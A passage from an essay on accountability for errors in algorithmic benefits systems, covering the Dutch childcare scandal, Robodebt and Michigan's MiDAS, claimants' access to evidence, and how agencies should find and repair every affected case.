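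Nevada's referees are in a similar position. If a draft ignores Elena's text message and the referee signs it after 15 minutes, the referee's name is on the ruling. It would be fair to blame her if she had time to find the message and didn't look. If her managers expected her to finish the review in five minutes, they made such a mistake likely and should answer for it. Excusing officials altogether would also be a mistake, because a referee who can never be at fault has less reason to read the file.

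When a benefits system makes an error, the blame often falls on the claimant. Dutch parents, Australian debtors and unemployed people in Michigan were suspected of cheating for years before anyone blamed the system. Elish described this happening to operators, but claimants have even less control over the machine.

Designers are responsible for what they build, so the people who put nationality into the Dutch model should answer for that choice. But the tax authority ran the model itself, so there was no outside company to blame for how officials used it. Even a perfect model would have left the group investigations and the all-or-nothing repayments in place.

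The agency should answer for errors first because only it can reopen every file and cancel the debts. Neither a court's approval nor a contractor's mistake excuses it for leaving claimants unpaid. It should pay them first and then recover the money from any vendor at fault, so that claimants can pay their rent while the agency and vendor argue over the contract. But taxpayers bear the cost and individual managers may face no consequences, so parliaments also need to know who received the warnings and ignored them.

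This answer also has limits, because the agency did not write the Dutch law and judges upheld the agency's interpretation of it. Those responsible for a harsh rule should answer for it even if every official and program applied it correctly.

### Access to evidence

To hold an agency responsible, a claimant usually needs evidence that is under the agency's control. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) examined 168 legal and regulatory disputes over algorithms in benefits, employment, credit and other fields. People who obtained at least some evidence about how the system had treated them won or secured a substantial settlement in 101 of 109 finished cases (93%), compared with one of 11 (9%) for those who obtained none. In that one case, California's unemployment agency had locked many people out of their benefits on suspicion of fraud, and public and political pressure ended the lockouts.

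Explanations made little difference. Among people with access to evidence, between 92% and 94% succeeded whether the organisation had explained its decision well, partly or not at all. All four cases with a detailed explanation but no evidence failed.

These figures don't prove that people win because they have evidence. Lawyers may turn away people who can't get any, and judges may order disclosure more readily when a claim already looks strong. One researcher did all the coding, and 11 cases is a small group. Stewart acknowledges the selection effects and treats the result as a sign of where challenges fail. The result fits what happened in Idaho and Arkansas, where disabled people could fight cuts to their care only after they found out how the formula worked.

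In Stewart's account, a claimant needs five things: access to evidence, the reasons for the agency's decision, somewhere to challenge it, a standard by which to judge it, and a remedy if she wins. South African appellants had a tribunal but could not give it new evidence. Hearing officers in disabled people's cases may have no standard except the algorithm's own result. Dutch parents won penalty payments for delay but still had no decision.

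To fill the gap in evidence, Stewart proposes letting people test the system that decided their case. Ana would re-enter her details with May wages of £900 instead of £1,800 and see whether the result changed. She could run up to 50 such tests on the version of the program that made the decision. For fraud detection, a licensed representative would run the tests, to make it harder for cheats to learn how to avoid the system. This would work well for coded rules and simple scores. With a language model, the agency would have to run each test several times because the output varies. The tests also can't expose an unlawful rule. Robodebt, for example, would have returned the same false debt every time.

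### Repairing every affected case

When someone wins a case, the agency usually corrects only that person's file. To correct the rest, it first has to find everyone the fault affected. This is easiest with coded rules, because the agency can rerun past claims through the corrected program. If a risk score was faulty, the agency can list everyone it checked because of the score, then look for those who lost benefits afterwards. Finding the people affected by faulty summaries is harder, because someone has to compare the old summaries with the files.

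The agency should then reverse the decisions itself. If it asks victims to come forward, it tends to miss the same people that appeals miss. In Telangana, families applied to restore only about a quarter of the food cards that the state had cancelled. Some of the others no longer qualified, but many may not have heard of the offer or had reason to trust it. Where the agency already holds the facts, it can restore the benefit, pay the arrears and cancel the debt without requiring an application. It also has to correct the data it sent to other agencies, or the person may lose a housing supplement next year because of the same error.

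Some losses require information from the victim, since no database records a broken marriage or a lost business. The agency can still choose who has to prove what. Dutch parents who want more than the standard sums must show that the authority's actions caused the damage, and how large it was. This rule is normal in damages claims, but it is hard on people who may have lost their papers when they lost their homes, and who first got into trouble because they couldn't produce documents.

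Old records limit what anyone can now establish. The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 Dutch parents had wrongly received compensation. If each got the minimum, the total would be €600 million. Palmen rejected the report as incorrect and incomplete. She explained that the tax authority's mailing records show that it sent a standard letter, but not whether or how the parent replied. Only reassessing every parent would settle the matter, and she refuses to do that because it would cause delay and distress. In March 2026, Ministerie van Financiën was still reporting to parliament on its progress in giving parents their own files.

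The government's choice is defensible. It created the gap in the records, so it should bear the cost of the resulting uncertainty, and a flat payment reached parents years before an exact calculation could have. But with better records, it would not have had to choose between paying some people wrongly and investigating all of them again.

For each decision, an agency needs to keep the data it used, the version of the program, the output, what the official saw and changed, the letters sent and received, and the reason for the result. Stewart proposes keeping logs for three years and letting missing records count against the organisation that should have kept them. The rule on missing records is sensible, but three years is too short for benefits. Michigan took about seven years after the MiDAS accusations ended to agree a settlement, and the Netherlands is still assessing damage from decisions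 more than a decade old.

Keeping intimate details about poor people for that long creates risks of its own, including leaks and the temptation to feed old files into a new risk score. The agency could bar everyday staff from the records and allow access only for appeals, audits and repair. Contracts should give the agency the same access to a vendor's logs and old program versions, even after the contract ends. Otherwise, an agency that changes vendors may no longer be able to work out whom the previous system harmed.
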